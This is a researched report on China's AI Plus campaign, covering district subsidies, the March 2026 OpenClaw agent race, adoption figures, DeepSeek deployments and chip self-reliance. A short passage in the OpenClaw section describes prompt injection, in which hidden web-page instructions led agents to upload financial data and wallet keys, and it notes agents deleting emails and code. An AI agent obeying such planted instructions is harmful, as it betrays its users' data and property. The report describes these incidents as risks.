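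Districts can also let AI companies supply public projects, as Longgang has done since 2024. Its officials review plans for schools, police systems and other public works to find places where new technology could fit. By October 2026 they had completed 381 such projects worth 21.7 billion yuan, and companies had used more than 400 new products and technologies in them, according to *从“建项目”到“育场景”* (Zhou Ke, 2026). Planned spending on the 131 projects that involve AI is 578 million yuan. One school tried out a ceiling microphone that uses AI to filter out noise, and more than 200 schools across Shenzhen now have it.

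Longgang has also decided who protects officials when an experiment fails, which the State Council left open in its AI Plus opinions. The district's science office, party discipline inspectors and auditors have jointly issued a list of cases in which officials will not be held responsible. An official's record on innovation also counts as "an important reference" in appointments. This links technology to promotion much more directly than anything in the national AI Plus documents.

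### Public money as a shareholder

Local governments can also buy stakes in companies, usually through government guidance funds. These state-backed funds invest in firms or in other funds to steer capital towards favoured industries. The amounts are modest for small companies. Nansha has set aside 100 million yuan for direct investment in very young firms, and Longgang proposed up to 10 million yuan for a single start-up.

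For a large model developer, the amounts can be far higher. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, announced three such investments in March 2025. State-backed investors in Hangzhou took part in a round of more than 1 billion yuan. Huafa, a state-owned group in Zhuhai, put in 500 million, and Chengdu's high-tech zone put in 300 million. Together these come to about 1.8 billion yuan within a month, 90 times Longgang's maximum compute refund, and the investors were in cities where Zhipu did not have its headquarters. Money on this scale can pay for training runs. It is harder to establish what the cities got in return, because the terms of such deals, including any promises about local offices, revenue or release dates, are rarely public.

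Some evidence suggests that officials are better investors than their critics assume. Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compared government and private venture funds in China. The government funds invested across more of the country and chose firms that looked weaker at the time, but those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen. Private investors also tended to follow the government's money, especially when a weak-looking firm had received direct investment from its home-town government.

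One explanation is that local officials know things about local firms that a distant investor can't see. But a weak firm also starts from a lower base, which makes fast growth easier, and a firm with a government shareholder may win government contracts more easily. In that case, its growth would partly reflect the state's own purchases.

### The OpenClaw race of March 2026

In March 2026, districts across China began competing over OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released the previous November. OpenClaw turns a language model into an AI agent. It has no model of its own, so users choose one and run the program on their own computers. The agent breaks a user's goal into smaller tasks and carries them out through email, calendars, chat apps and other software. It also keeps a memory of its earlier work. For example, a user might ask it to check their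 inbox regularly and answer certain messages.

An agent with that much access can do a lot of damage. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions on a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. Gordon reports that attackers have tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Other agents have deleted emails and code libraries.

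Chinese companies took up the AI agent OpenClaw before local governments did. Moonshot, a leading model developer, released its own version, Kimi Claw, in February. In the first week of March, the technology company Tencent held an installation session in Shenzhen that attracted children and pensioners as well as programmers, according to Baptista's *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*. People called using OpenClaw "raising a lobster", after its logo.

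On 7 March, the Longgang District government published a draft policy, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, which proposed "lobster service zones" where people could have the OpenClaw agent installed for free. A company that bought or built an OpenClaw system would get back up to 40% of the cost, capped at 2 million yuan a year. Developers could get up to 2 million yuan for contributing important code to international projects, writing add-ons for local industries or connecting the agent to robots. The district would pay 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device with the agent ready to run. It would also offer new arrivals three months of free compute, two months of free housing and up to 18 months of cheaper office space.

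The high-tech zone in Wuxi, a manufacturing city near Shanghai, followed with 12 measures on 9 March. Zhang reports in *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* that they include up to 1 million yuan for cloud platforms that install the OpenClaw agent for free and up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in areas such as robots and automated inspection. Projects that used OpenClaw to develop AI models for industry would get 500,000 yuan.

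Changshu, a city near Suzhou, published 13 measures the same evening, gmt8press (2026) reported. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments* describes 15 more from the high-tech zone in Hefei. On 10 March, Longhua, another Shenzhen district, offered up to 20 million yuan for key projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).

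| Place | Draft made public, 2026 | Measures | Largest sum on offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 March | 10 | 10 million yuan, as equity | Longgang District government |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 9 March | 12 | 5 million yuan | Zhang |
| Changshu | 9 March | 13 | 6 million yuan | gmt8press |
| Hefei high-tech zone | By 9 March | 15 | 10 million yuan | Baptista, Nikkei Asia |
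| Longhua, Shenzhen | 10 March | 10 | 20 million yuan | Shenzhen Daily |

Districts in Nanjing and Hangzhou soon joined in. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, found that the packages were nearly identical, with free installation, subsidised compute and communities for one-person companies. Luo and colleagues had found that local leaders avoid copying close rivals unless the policy comes from Beijing. Here neighbouring districts copied each other within days, and Baptista notes that in all the drafts he looked at, local governments described their measures as part of AI Plus. The link to a central policy may have made copying a rival respectable.

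An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of these moves were "simply following the trend", and that officials had to keep talking about AI because "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". Her province had little AI industry, so its only realistic option was to find a few more uses for the technology. A year earlier, her government had pushed its staff to use DeepSeek's models, but they now mostly used ByteDance's Doubao, which suited their work better.

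Cheng argues that the districts, which used to compete for firms and staff, now compete for running agents and heavy use of compute. Longgang's draft only partly supports this. It refunds spending on agents and models, but it also pays graduates to register as residents and houses founders who move in from elsewhere. The district would count a founder who moves from Wuxi for a free flat as a success, even though China as a whole gains nothing.

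### Central warnings and local exceptions

While the districts were promoting OpenClaw, central bodies were warning about it. According to Cheng, China's National Vulnerability Database warned that badly configured installations carry serious cybersecurity risks. On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises had been warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices. By 22 March, the national internet emergency centre and other bodies had published a guide to using it safely, according to the technology news site DoNews.

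The central government stopped short of a ban, and China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* describes it as tacitly allowing local experiments while it worried about security. The warnings and the subsidies could mostly coexist because the warnings about work devices concerned government agencies and state firms, while the districts mainly subsidised private companies and individual founders.

They did conflict over use inside government. Longgang wanted to reward showcase OpenClaw projects in fields that included government services. Futian, another district of Shenzhen, introduced a "Government Lobster" to take tedious work off its front-line staff. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the agent runs inside the government's external network and relies on its existing cloud security. Futian's officials seem to have focused on how to install an agent safely rather than whether to have one.

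The drafts also differed in how much they would do to reduce the risk. Wuxi would require cloud platforms to block OpenClaw from folders that hold sensitive data, though this would not stop an agent from deleting files in other folders. It also wanted to explore a centre to advise companies on compliance. Longgang promised to remove personal details from the public data it shared, but its ten points set no security conditions for the agents themselves.

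As a technical fix, Chinese companies sold versions that use a Chinese model and keep the data on the user's machine or on servers in China. This addresses Beijing's fear of data leaving the country but does much less about prompt injection, because a hidden instruction can fool a Chinese model too. National rules on agents followed in May.

### What became of the drafts

Longgang invited comments on its draft until 6 April, according to Coinlive, and left the starting date blank. It is unclear whether Longgang or Wuxi ever adopted their drafts in that form. When Zhou Ke described Longgang's programme of public projects in October, the district was showcasing AI and Huawei's operating system, HarmonyOS, and the article didn't mention OpenClaw.

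Support for one-person companies started earlier, lasted longer and spread further. Zhejiang Daily's *“一人公司”成长三角创投新风口* (2026) reports that Wuxi's economic development zone published a three-year programme on 12 December 2025, and that Nanjing opened a large community for such companies the same day. Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, issued a plan on 16 March 2026, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026). Lin-gang adopted its measures nine days later. Hubei and Hainan adopted support schemes on 15 May, according to *China (Hubei Province)* and *China (Hainan Province)* by Global Trade Alert, which tracks state aid. Jiangsu's government announced its measures in July in *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026).

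Beijing's districts had not competed in March, but they began to that summer. Dongcheng proposed to refund half of a one-person company's spending on compute or models, up to 1 million yuan. Fengtai would refund 20–30% of compute costs, up to 3 million yuan, according to Beijing News' *北京多区竞发“英雄帖” AI“一人公司”迎来黄金时代* (2026). Dongcheng said companies urgently wanted the policy, so it allowed seven days for comments, compared with the month Longgang had allowed in March. Officials also no longer focused on a single product. Dongcheng District government's *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施* covers large models, agents and other AI tools without naming OpenClaw.

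The number of communities for one-person companies rose from 95 to 618 in the first half of 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Hangzhou sees rise of AI-driven one-person companies* (2026). Hangzhou alone has more than 50 and aims to have over 100 by 2028. But these communities mostly provide office space, which a local government can open whether or not anyone needs it. An industry white paper from April, *2026中国OPC白皮书*, cites a newspaper's finding that about 30% of the desks in four cities' communities were empty in March, before much of this expansion. It also puts founders' median income below 7,000 yuan (about $1,000) a month. The paper concludes that founders need cheap compute and paying customers more than desks.

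Some communities have filled up. Zero Cube, a rent-free community in Lin-gang, had attracted more than 300 teams by the end of June. Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Zero Cube emerges as a fertile ground for OPC development* describes this as almost a third of all one-person companies in Shanghai, which implies only about 900 in a city of some 25 million. Lin-gang's own target is more than 1,000 one-person companies by 2028. In Nansha, 16 companies had moved into the main community by August.

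These businesses mostly build products on existing models. One founder in Hangzhou, who uses AI to write 80% of his code, has made an essay-marking app with more than 15,000 users. Subsidies for such firms speed up rollout, if they have any effect. They can also bring some money to the developers of large models, because a district that refunds half of a founder's model costs is in effect paying that half to the developer. Funding a training run this way would take a very large number of founders.

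### Beijing's objection to copying

The central government warned against this kind of race before it began. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked at a conference on urban policy whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In late August, days after the State Council released the AI Plus opinions, Zhang Kailin of the NDRC said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach". Fortune links both remarks to the electric car industry, where overcapacity had helped push prices down.

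At the same briefing, the NDRC promised to keep issuing vouchers that subsidise companies' use of compute, as Nurmamat reports in *China doubles down on AI*. So local officials heard both a warning against excess and a promise of more support. The warning was general, so each district could believe the excess was somewhere else. Six months later, local officials were copying each other's lobster subsidies.

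The NDRC also encourages local governments to copy programmes it approves of. In October 2026 it named Longgang's programme of public projects a national model case, which other places are meant to follow. Longgang had added no public investment for the programme, which probably made it attractive to planners who worry about waste.

Fang, Li and Lu linked industrial policy to overcapacity, which gives Beijing's worry some support. They used language models to sort about 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and combined the results with data on firms. The documents end before the AI Plus campaign, so the findings are evidence of what Chinese industrial policy has tended to produce, but not of its effect on AI.

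Duplication in AI is easiest to see in data centres. In 2025, Reuters' *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course* described local governments borrowing to hoard chips and build centres, many of which stood idle. The situation looked better a year later. *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (Yan, 2026) reports that China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, to 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second). MIIT put the utilisation rate of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4%. If that rate applies to AI computing, about 625 exaflops were unused, equal to roughly four-fifths of China's AI computing capacity a year earlier. Some spare capacity is normal, especially after such fast growth, and a national average doesn't show how many centres are empty.

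When local governments each build their own computing centres, they help deploy AI more than they help improve its capabilities, even if every centre is full. Training a frontier model requires a great many chips with fast connections between them, so small centres scattered across the provinces can serve users but can't replace one big cluster. For example, the centre in Lichuan, a mountain town in Hubei, runs at more than 80% of capacity, doing work for tourism, local government and a satellite company, but it has only about 150 petaflops, less than one ten-thousandth of the national total.

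The provincial plans for 2026–30 show some division of labour. Xiao Hongwei, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, told Xinhua that regions are building on their own strengths. Anhui is investing in chips and Hubei in optical equipment, while Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have clean energy for data centres. This division partly reflects industries these places already had. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all want to lead in technology, industry and applications. Most provinces plan computing infrastructure, but far fewer back general-purpose models, so the remaining duplication is concentrated in the cheaper and simpler parts of the industry.

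### Can wasteful races still produce strong firms?

Defenders of these races usually point to China's electric car industry, which came out of one. Local governments backed far too many carmakers and wasted most of the money on the losers, but BYD became one of the world's strongest car companies. If nobody can tell in advance which firm will succeed, paying for many attempts may be better than choosing one. Reuters accepts that the system helped to create BYD, but points to the chip industry, where the state put billions of dollars into chosen champions such as Wuhan Hongxin and Tsinghua Unigroup, and many of them collapsed.

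The OpenClaw subsidies only loosely resemble either case. A subsidised car factory's machinery, trained workers and suppliers remain even if its first owner goes bankrupt, whereas someone who gets a subsidised installation of free software learns to work an agent but may soon switch to a different one, as the official's colleagues switched from DeepSeek to Doubao. Local governments seem more likely to produce a strong AI company when they buy shares, as in Zhipu's case, or provide a demanding first customer.

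DeepSeek's history also suggests that strong firms don't need such a race. Reuters describes it as an "under-the-radar" private company that nobody had expected to succeed. According to DoNews, DeepSeek was seeking 70 billion yuan from investors in May 2026, and Tencent was among those planning to take part. That is 3,500 times the largest sum any district offered in the OpenClaw race.

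## Did the campaign make firms and public bodies adopt AI faster?

Chinese companies, hospitals and government offices adopted AI very quickly in 2025 and 2026, but much of that growth came before the State Council issued its AI Plus opinions in late August 2025. It is hard to tell how much the campaign has added since, because official adoption figures range from about 30% to more than 80% and companies have good reason to exaggerate their use of a technology the state favours.

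### Why the official figures disagree

The highest figure, from the NDRC, is an overall AI penetration rate above 80% in China's "key industries", according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), published on 1 December. Three months earlier, Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) reported that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) had adopted AI.

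A third figure lies between them. The research firm IDC estimated that the share of industrial companies using AI or agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, and the NDRC has quoted this estimate, according to China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). The three figures very likely measure different things, because otherwise many manufacturers would have given up AI between 2025 and August 2026.

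Xinhua doesn't explain which industries are "key", or what a company has to do to count as a user. These choices can easily account for the gap. Suppose a province has 1,000 manufacturers. A hundred are large, with revenue of 5 billion yuan each, and the other 900 have revenue of 100 million yuan each. In production, 92 of the large firms and 208 of the smaller ones use AI. Another 520 firms use it only in the office, where staff write emails with a chatbot.

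| What officials count | Calculation | Penetration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in production | 300 of 1,000 firms | 30% |
| Those firms' share of total revenue | 481 billion of 590 billion yuan | 81% |
| Firms where anyone uses an AI tool | 820 of 1,000 firms | 82% |

All three rates are correct for the same province on the same day. Officials could get an even higher rate by counting industries instead of firms, because a whole industry would count as using AI if one of its factories had a working AI system.

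The 80% figure also doesn't show how fast adoption is rising. Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, had already given it on 7 July 2026, according to a report from the time, *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). "Above 80%" would be true in both July and December whether use grew a lot in between or not at all.

Some other official counts use different units. Xinhua reports that China's leading smart factories apply AI in more than 70% of their "work scenarios", which measures how widely AI has spread inside a small group of advanced plants. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang said that China had more than 56,000 smart factories, according to a state television report carried by National Business Daily. That figure counts factories with some level of automation, and it can't be turned into a rate without the total number of factories.

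Sales of new devices could help officials meet the 70% target for 2027. Chinese companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and similar devices in 2025. Zhu and Zhang report that Wang expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026.

### What surveys and usage data add

The most consistent series covers individual users. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that publishes internet statistics twice a year, counts people who have used a generative AI product in the previous six months. It counted 515 million in June 2025, 266 million more than in December 2024 (Cao 2025, *China bolsters governance as AI usage, popularity rise*). By December 2025 the number had reached 602 million, or about 43% of the population (Cao 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*).

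China gained about 266 million users in the first half of 2025 and 87 million in the second. Three-quarters of the year's growth came before the State Council issued its opinions, so they can't explain that growth. The later slowdown doesn't prove that the opinions had no effect, because growth might have slowed anyway once the most eager people had signed up.

Surveys of narrower groups give much higher rates. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026), 89% of online adults in China said they used AI tools, compared with 86% in India and 79% in South Korea. CNNIC's percentage is lower partly because it includes small children and people who don't go online, and partly because it is older. Most of this use is simple. China Innovation Watch reports that 76% of Chinese users mainly ask questions, and only 10.8% generate code.

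Companies also report a lot of AI use, but few report much benefit. Zhang (2026), in *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*, describes a survey of 160 Chinese firms by the consultancy Accenture. Of the firms that had run AI pilots, 88% had moved past the trial stage, up from 46% a year earlier. But only 14% of firms, up from 9%, had got substantial value from AI, which Accenture defined as a rise of more than 10% in production efficiency, or more than 5% in revenue or profit. Of the firms that had introduced AI assistants, 18% had systematically redesigned their work around them.

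The jump from 46% to 88% may partly reflect a change in the question, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that adoption sped up after August 2025. Yicai's *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity* described the 46% figure, which Accenture published in July 2025, as the share of firms using generative AI across their functions and processes. A firm can finish a pilot and use the result in one department without meeting that standard.

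Company surveys also tend to miss small firms. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed just over 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44% of whom worked for firms with more than 5,000 employees. Such a survey is useful for studying head offices but provides almost no evidence about workshops with 40 staff.

Data on actual use don't depend on what companies choose to report, but they are an imperfect measure of adoption. Chinese users now use hundreds of trillions of tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a day, according to Wang. That is far more than in 2025, and announcements alone could not produce such growth. But Accenture found that the same task can take up to 17 times as many tokens depending on how a company sets it up. Some firms had also ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, which rewards waste.

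Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that higher productivity per worker in each industry would probably be a better sign of success than the number of robots installed. Like Sheehan, she reads the State Council's percentages as signals, so meeting them would prove little about economic benefit.

Her test would detect a hospital that bought a model and left it unused, but it is slow, because a company that adopts AI has to pay for data, training and reorganisation before its measured productivity rises, and productivity can fall in the meantime. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (Rech, Musa and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Chinese listed firms in which AI was associated with no gain in gross operating efficiency and with lower net efficiency. Productivity also changes for other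 reasons, such as a recovery in exports or a round of lay-offs. Productivity is the better measure of whether AI Plus is worth the money, but researchers would still need a reliable measure of adoption to find out whether the campaign made firms start sooner.

Companies outside China also see weak returns from AI. McKinsey's China chief told Caixin Global in *McKinsey's China Chief Explains Why Some Businesses Haven't Reaped the Benefits* (2026) that Chinese companies are the most active adopters but have trouble turning use into business value. McKinsey's worldwide survey of November 2025 showed a similar pattern, with about 90% of companies experimenting with AI and fewer than 10% using it across the whole organisation.

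### The rush to install DeepSeek

The fastest wave of public-sector adoption began six months before the AI Plus opinions. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and adapt for free. On 10 February, Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) reported that Longgang district was the first government body in Shenzhen to install R1 and had made it available to all its departments. A year later, Longgang also started the race to subsidise OpenClaw.

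By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek, according to a Chinese think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, used it for a chatbot, a public hotline and a system for dispatching emergency services. Beijing's city government introduced an "AI civil servant" to help businesses register and fill in forms.

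No central order seems to have started this. Thome notes that the central government had not announced whether it would use DeepSeek, and that local agencies were adopting it on their own. Companies moved just as fast. Three weeks after R1's release, the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan said it was using the model to track cargo and vehicles, and by mid-February the carmaker BYD had announced a driver-assistance system that used DeepSeek.

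Political signals still played some part. The AI Plus slogan had been in use since 2024, and the government's annual work report in March 2025 called for extensive use of large models. But the first installations came a month before that report, so officials were at most anticipating what their superiors would want.

Hospitals adopted DeepSeek's models on a similar scale. At least 300 were using them for diagnosis and medical decision support by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025). For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and social media accounts of China's top 100 hospitals. The first hospital announced an installation on 10 February, and 37 had done so within a month. By late June the researchers had found 58 installations in 48 hospitals. Most of the installations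 were meant to help doctors make clinical decisions.

Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned any assessment before the model went into use. Thirteen gave results, and five identified possible risks and ways to deal with them. None explained how the hospital had done its evaluation, so outsiders could not check it. A hospital may test a model carefully and not write about it, so these numbers don't show how many hospitals skipped testing. Jiang and colleagues also found that hospitals tended to report better performance and fewer risks than published research did.

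In a 2025 viewpoint in the American medical journal JAMA, medical researchers in China warned that hospitals had moved "too fast, too soon". They worried that some doctors would rely too heavily on plausible but wrong answers, while more careful doctors would have to check the output under time pressure. Many hospitals ran the model on their own servers to protect patient data, but the researchers said this left security to hospitals that often lacked the means to provide it.

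One of the authors, the ophthalmologist Wong Tien-yin of Tsinghua University, told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate, test and monitor a model in a hospital. He feared that a serious accident could destroy trust and delay medical AI by years. If he is right, fast adoption in 2025 could slow adoption later.

The CAC and NDRC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (October 2025) set some limits for government offices. Counties and lower levels of government should, in principle, use the models and computing power of the level above them instead of building their own. For common tasks such as drafting documents, offices should use only products that have completed filing. The agencies also warned against "digital formalism", which includes redundant systems and forcing staff to use tools that don't help them.

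These guidelines came only six weeks after the State Council had told the same officials to speed up. They don't require any office to stop using AI, and they encourage experiments with agents. They should mainly reduce the number of separate installations, so the number of governments with "their own" model could fall while more civil servants use one.

Many of the early installations may have seen little use. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, draws on an article by Erica Zhao for the Chinese technology site Leiphone about "all-in-one machines", servers sold with DeepSeek already installed. State firms and local governments often bought AI in this form. Zhao asked many people in the industry about repeat orders and found only one major supplier that had received any, from a research institute that bought two machines. From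 April, enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten.

Ding concludes that the early buyers mostly wanted to say they had adopted DeepSeek. Vendors told Zhao that they would demonstrate a machine to a hospital's leaders and get no questions afterwards. Large hospitals found that the machines could not serve enough people at once, and small hospitals often had computer systems too old to connect to the machines. Some suppliers announced that a product was ready before they had adapted it.

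This evidence comes largely from people who sell hardware, so it reflects disappointing sales more than AI use in general. A government office can abandon its machine and keep using AI through an app. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to treat the counts of 72 governments or 300 hospitals as a measure of how much they used AI.

### What happens when researchers compare cities

Economists have tried to separate the effect of policy from the general spread of AI by comparing cities. The government began to name pilot zones for AI in 2019, and a city that became one can serve as a test case if similar cities did not. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the pilot cities with the change elsewhere:

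effect = (pilot cities after − pilot cities before) − (other cities after − other cities before)

Suppose the average pilot city goes from 100 AI companies to 180, while the average for other cities goes from 100 to 130. The estimated effect of the policy is 80 − 30 = 50 companies. This estimate is right only if the pilot cities would also have gained 30 companies without the policy. If they already had advantages and would have gained 60 anyway, the true effect is 20.

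Han, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance*, used this method on 283 cities from 2012 to 2023. Nine of the cities were in pilot zones for the "innovative application" of AI. Pilot status was associated with more AI companies (a coefficient of 2.030) and a higher density of robots (7.612), both statistically significant. The effect on their main outcome, a patent-based index of urban innovation, generally grew in the years after a city joined.

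The policy may not have caused all of this. The nine cities include Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Guangzhou, which are among the most likely places in China for an AI industry to grow, with or without a pilot zone. Han and colleagues found no significant difference in innovation trends before the policy, but this can't rule out a later boom that helped technology centres more than other cities. The estimate for AI companies is also 37 times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and such precision is hard to believe with only nine pilot cities.

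The estimated size of the effect also depends heavily on the method. For the innovation index, the estimate was 3.789 without control variables, 2.189 with them, and 0.750 with a newer technique designed for policies that start at different times in different places. All three are positive, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

Even a perfect estimate would not answer the question about adoption, because a city can have many AI companies whose customers are all elsewhere, and many factory robots use no AI in the modern sense. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* makes a bigger assumption. It treats a company's location in one of 18 zones, created under a separate science ministry programme, as a sign that the company uses AI more, but a study of adoption would need to prove that the zones have this effect.

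Another approach is to count policies. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) covers 1,343 local AI policies from 2016 to 2022, many of which offered firms subsidies or tax breaks. The researchers use the number of active policies in a firm's province to predict its AI investment, then study how that investment affects its productivity. They argue that firms often could not have anticipated the incentives. But provinces with strong AI industries probably write more AI policies, and a simple count gives a vague statement of support the same weight as a large subsidy.

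Studies that measure adoption directly usually rely on what companies write about themselves. Rech and colleagues searched the annual reports of listed Chinese companies outside software and IT for 72 AI-related terms. By 2020–21, about half of the companies showed some AI activity, several times IDC's figure of 9.6% for industrial companies in 2024. The terms include "Internet of Things" and "big data analytics", so a company could count as an AI adopter without using any AI. Rech and colleagues also warn that pressure from above can lead to symbolic adoption and rebranding.

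Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this exaggeration in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* by looking for companies that talked about AI more than their patents would predict. They linked the gap to "subsidy extraction" and later breaches of regulations. The talk also seems to have brought cheaper loans for a time. After the 14th Five-Year Plan of 2021, borrowing costs for companies that habitually exaggerated rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points more than for other firms, which Xu and colleagues attribute to lenders starting to check companies' claims about AI.

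Patents are a poor measure of AI use, though. A steelmaker that runs its furnaces with a purchased model may talk a lot about AI and have no AI patents, and this method would make it look dishonest. The findings on subsidies and violations reduce this concern for the group as a whole. They also suggest that AI Plus, with its new subsidies and public lists of benchmark firms, gives companies another reason to overstate their use of AI.

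### How much would have happened anyway?

Cheap models explain a large part of the rollout. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* describes balancing computing power against cost as a key consideration for most hospitals, and recommends smaller versions of the model for those with tight budgets. Prices have stayed low since then. According to China Innovation Watch, DeepSeek's V3.2 costs about a twenty-fifth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

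People were also responding to generative AI before the government's campaign. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) documents a surge in new companies after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, especially small ones in parts of China where AI was most relevant to local business. The surge remains when the researchers leave out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. This suggests that entrepreneurs saw the opportunity without help from the State Council, although starting a company is not the same as adopting AI.

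Consumers in several other countries took up AI about as fast as China's did, without an AI Plus campaign. S&P Global Market Intelligence found that use among online adults had nearly doubled since 2024 in both South Korea and China, and India is only three percentage points behind China. In the United States, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put use at 54.6% of working-age adults in 2025, which is higher than CNNIC's figure for China, although CNNIC counts people of all ages. The comparison is rough, and all of these countries have AI policies of their own, so it doesn't show what happens with no government support.

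The timing of the company data supports the same conclusion. The NDRC quoted IDC's 47.5% figure at a briefing on 29 August 2025, within days of the opinions' release. Nearly all of that fivefold rise in industrial use therefore came before firms could have responded to the document, unless the figure is inflated, in which case it isn't evidence of fast adoption.

None of this rules out an effect from the state's longer-running support for AI. The officials who bought DeepSeek machines for appearances had a political motive before August 2025, and no study separates that motive from the appeal of a good free model. The evidence does suggest that AI adoption was already booming when the August opinions were issued. The opinions probably made very little difference to consumers. They may have led some private companies to adopt AI sooner, especially where a district paid part of the bill, but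 low prices and the fear of falling behind competitors would have pushed most of these firms towards AI anyway.

The campaign has probably sped up adoption most in the state sector, where managers face less competition and care more about political approval. The NDRC has set up more than 30 national bases where companies can test AI applications before they buy them, and has pushed state-owned enterprises to open more than 1,000 uses to AI suppliers. It now wants to prioritize mining, work at height and disaster response. A private developer would struggle to enter a state-owned coal mine without an invitation, so official pressure could bring AI into such places years earlier than the market would.

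The same pressure is riskier in a hospital or a school, where results are harder to measure. Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could go first because their problems are clear and the benefits are easy to count. In education, healthcare and public governance, he advised expanding steadily and warned against simply following the trend. Hospitals and local governments had been among the first to follow it in February 2025.

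## Do self-reliance goals speed up or slow down the building of stronger models?

China's self-reliance goals have probably slowed the development of its strongest AI models so far, though less than US export controls have. The government helps developers pay for compute, but it also presses them to use Chinese chips, which are slower and harder to train on than those of the American company Nvidia. Developers face these drawbacks now, while most of the benefit depends on Chinese chipmakers catching up later.

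### What the state contributes

Training a larger model takes money, chips, buildings and electricity, and the Chinese state helps with all of them. Cities bought shares in Zhipu in 2025, and state telecoms operators are building computing clusters. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) names state capital as one of the forces behind China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

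AI companies that are still losing money can also raise funds for training by listing on the stock market. In June 2025 China's securities regulator made it easier for them to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, and the developers Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those with Nvidia chips. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so part of this subsidy only offsets their higher power costs.

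The largest developers have far more money of their own. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 60% in a year, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). That is about 28 times what three cities' investors put into Zhipu in March 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. If chips are the limit, extra state money mostly helps developers bid against each other for them, unless it pays for making more chips.

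### DeepSeek's failed attempt on Huawei chips

The best-documented delay is that of R2, the planned successor to DeepSeek's R1 model. Olcott and Wu (2025) reported it in the Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*, citing three people familiar with the matter. After R1 came out in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on the Ascend chips but met persistent technical problems, which were the main reason for the delay. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

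DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in May 2025, according to a summary of the article on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. The summary lists weaknesses of Huawei's chips: unstable operation, slower connections between chips, and poorer software.

These weaknesses harm training more than inference, because one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up thousands of chips during training, while inference uses small groups of chips to answer different users.

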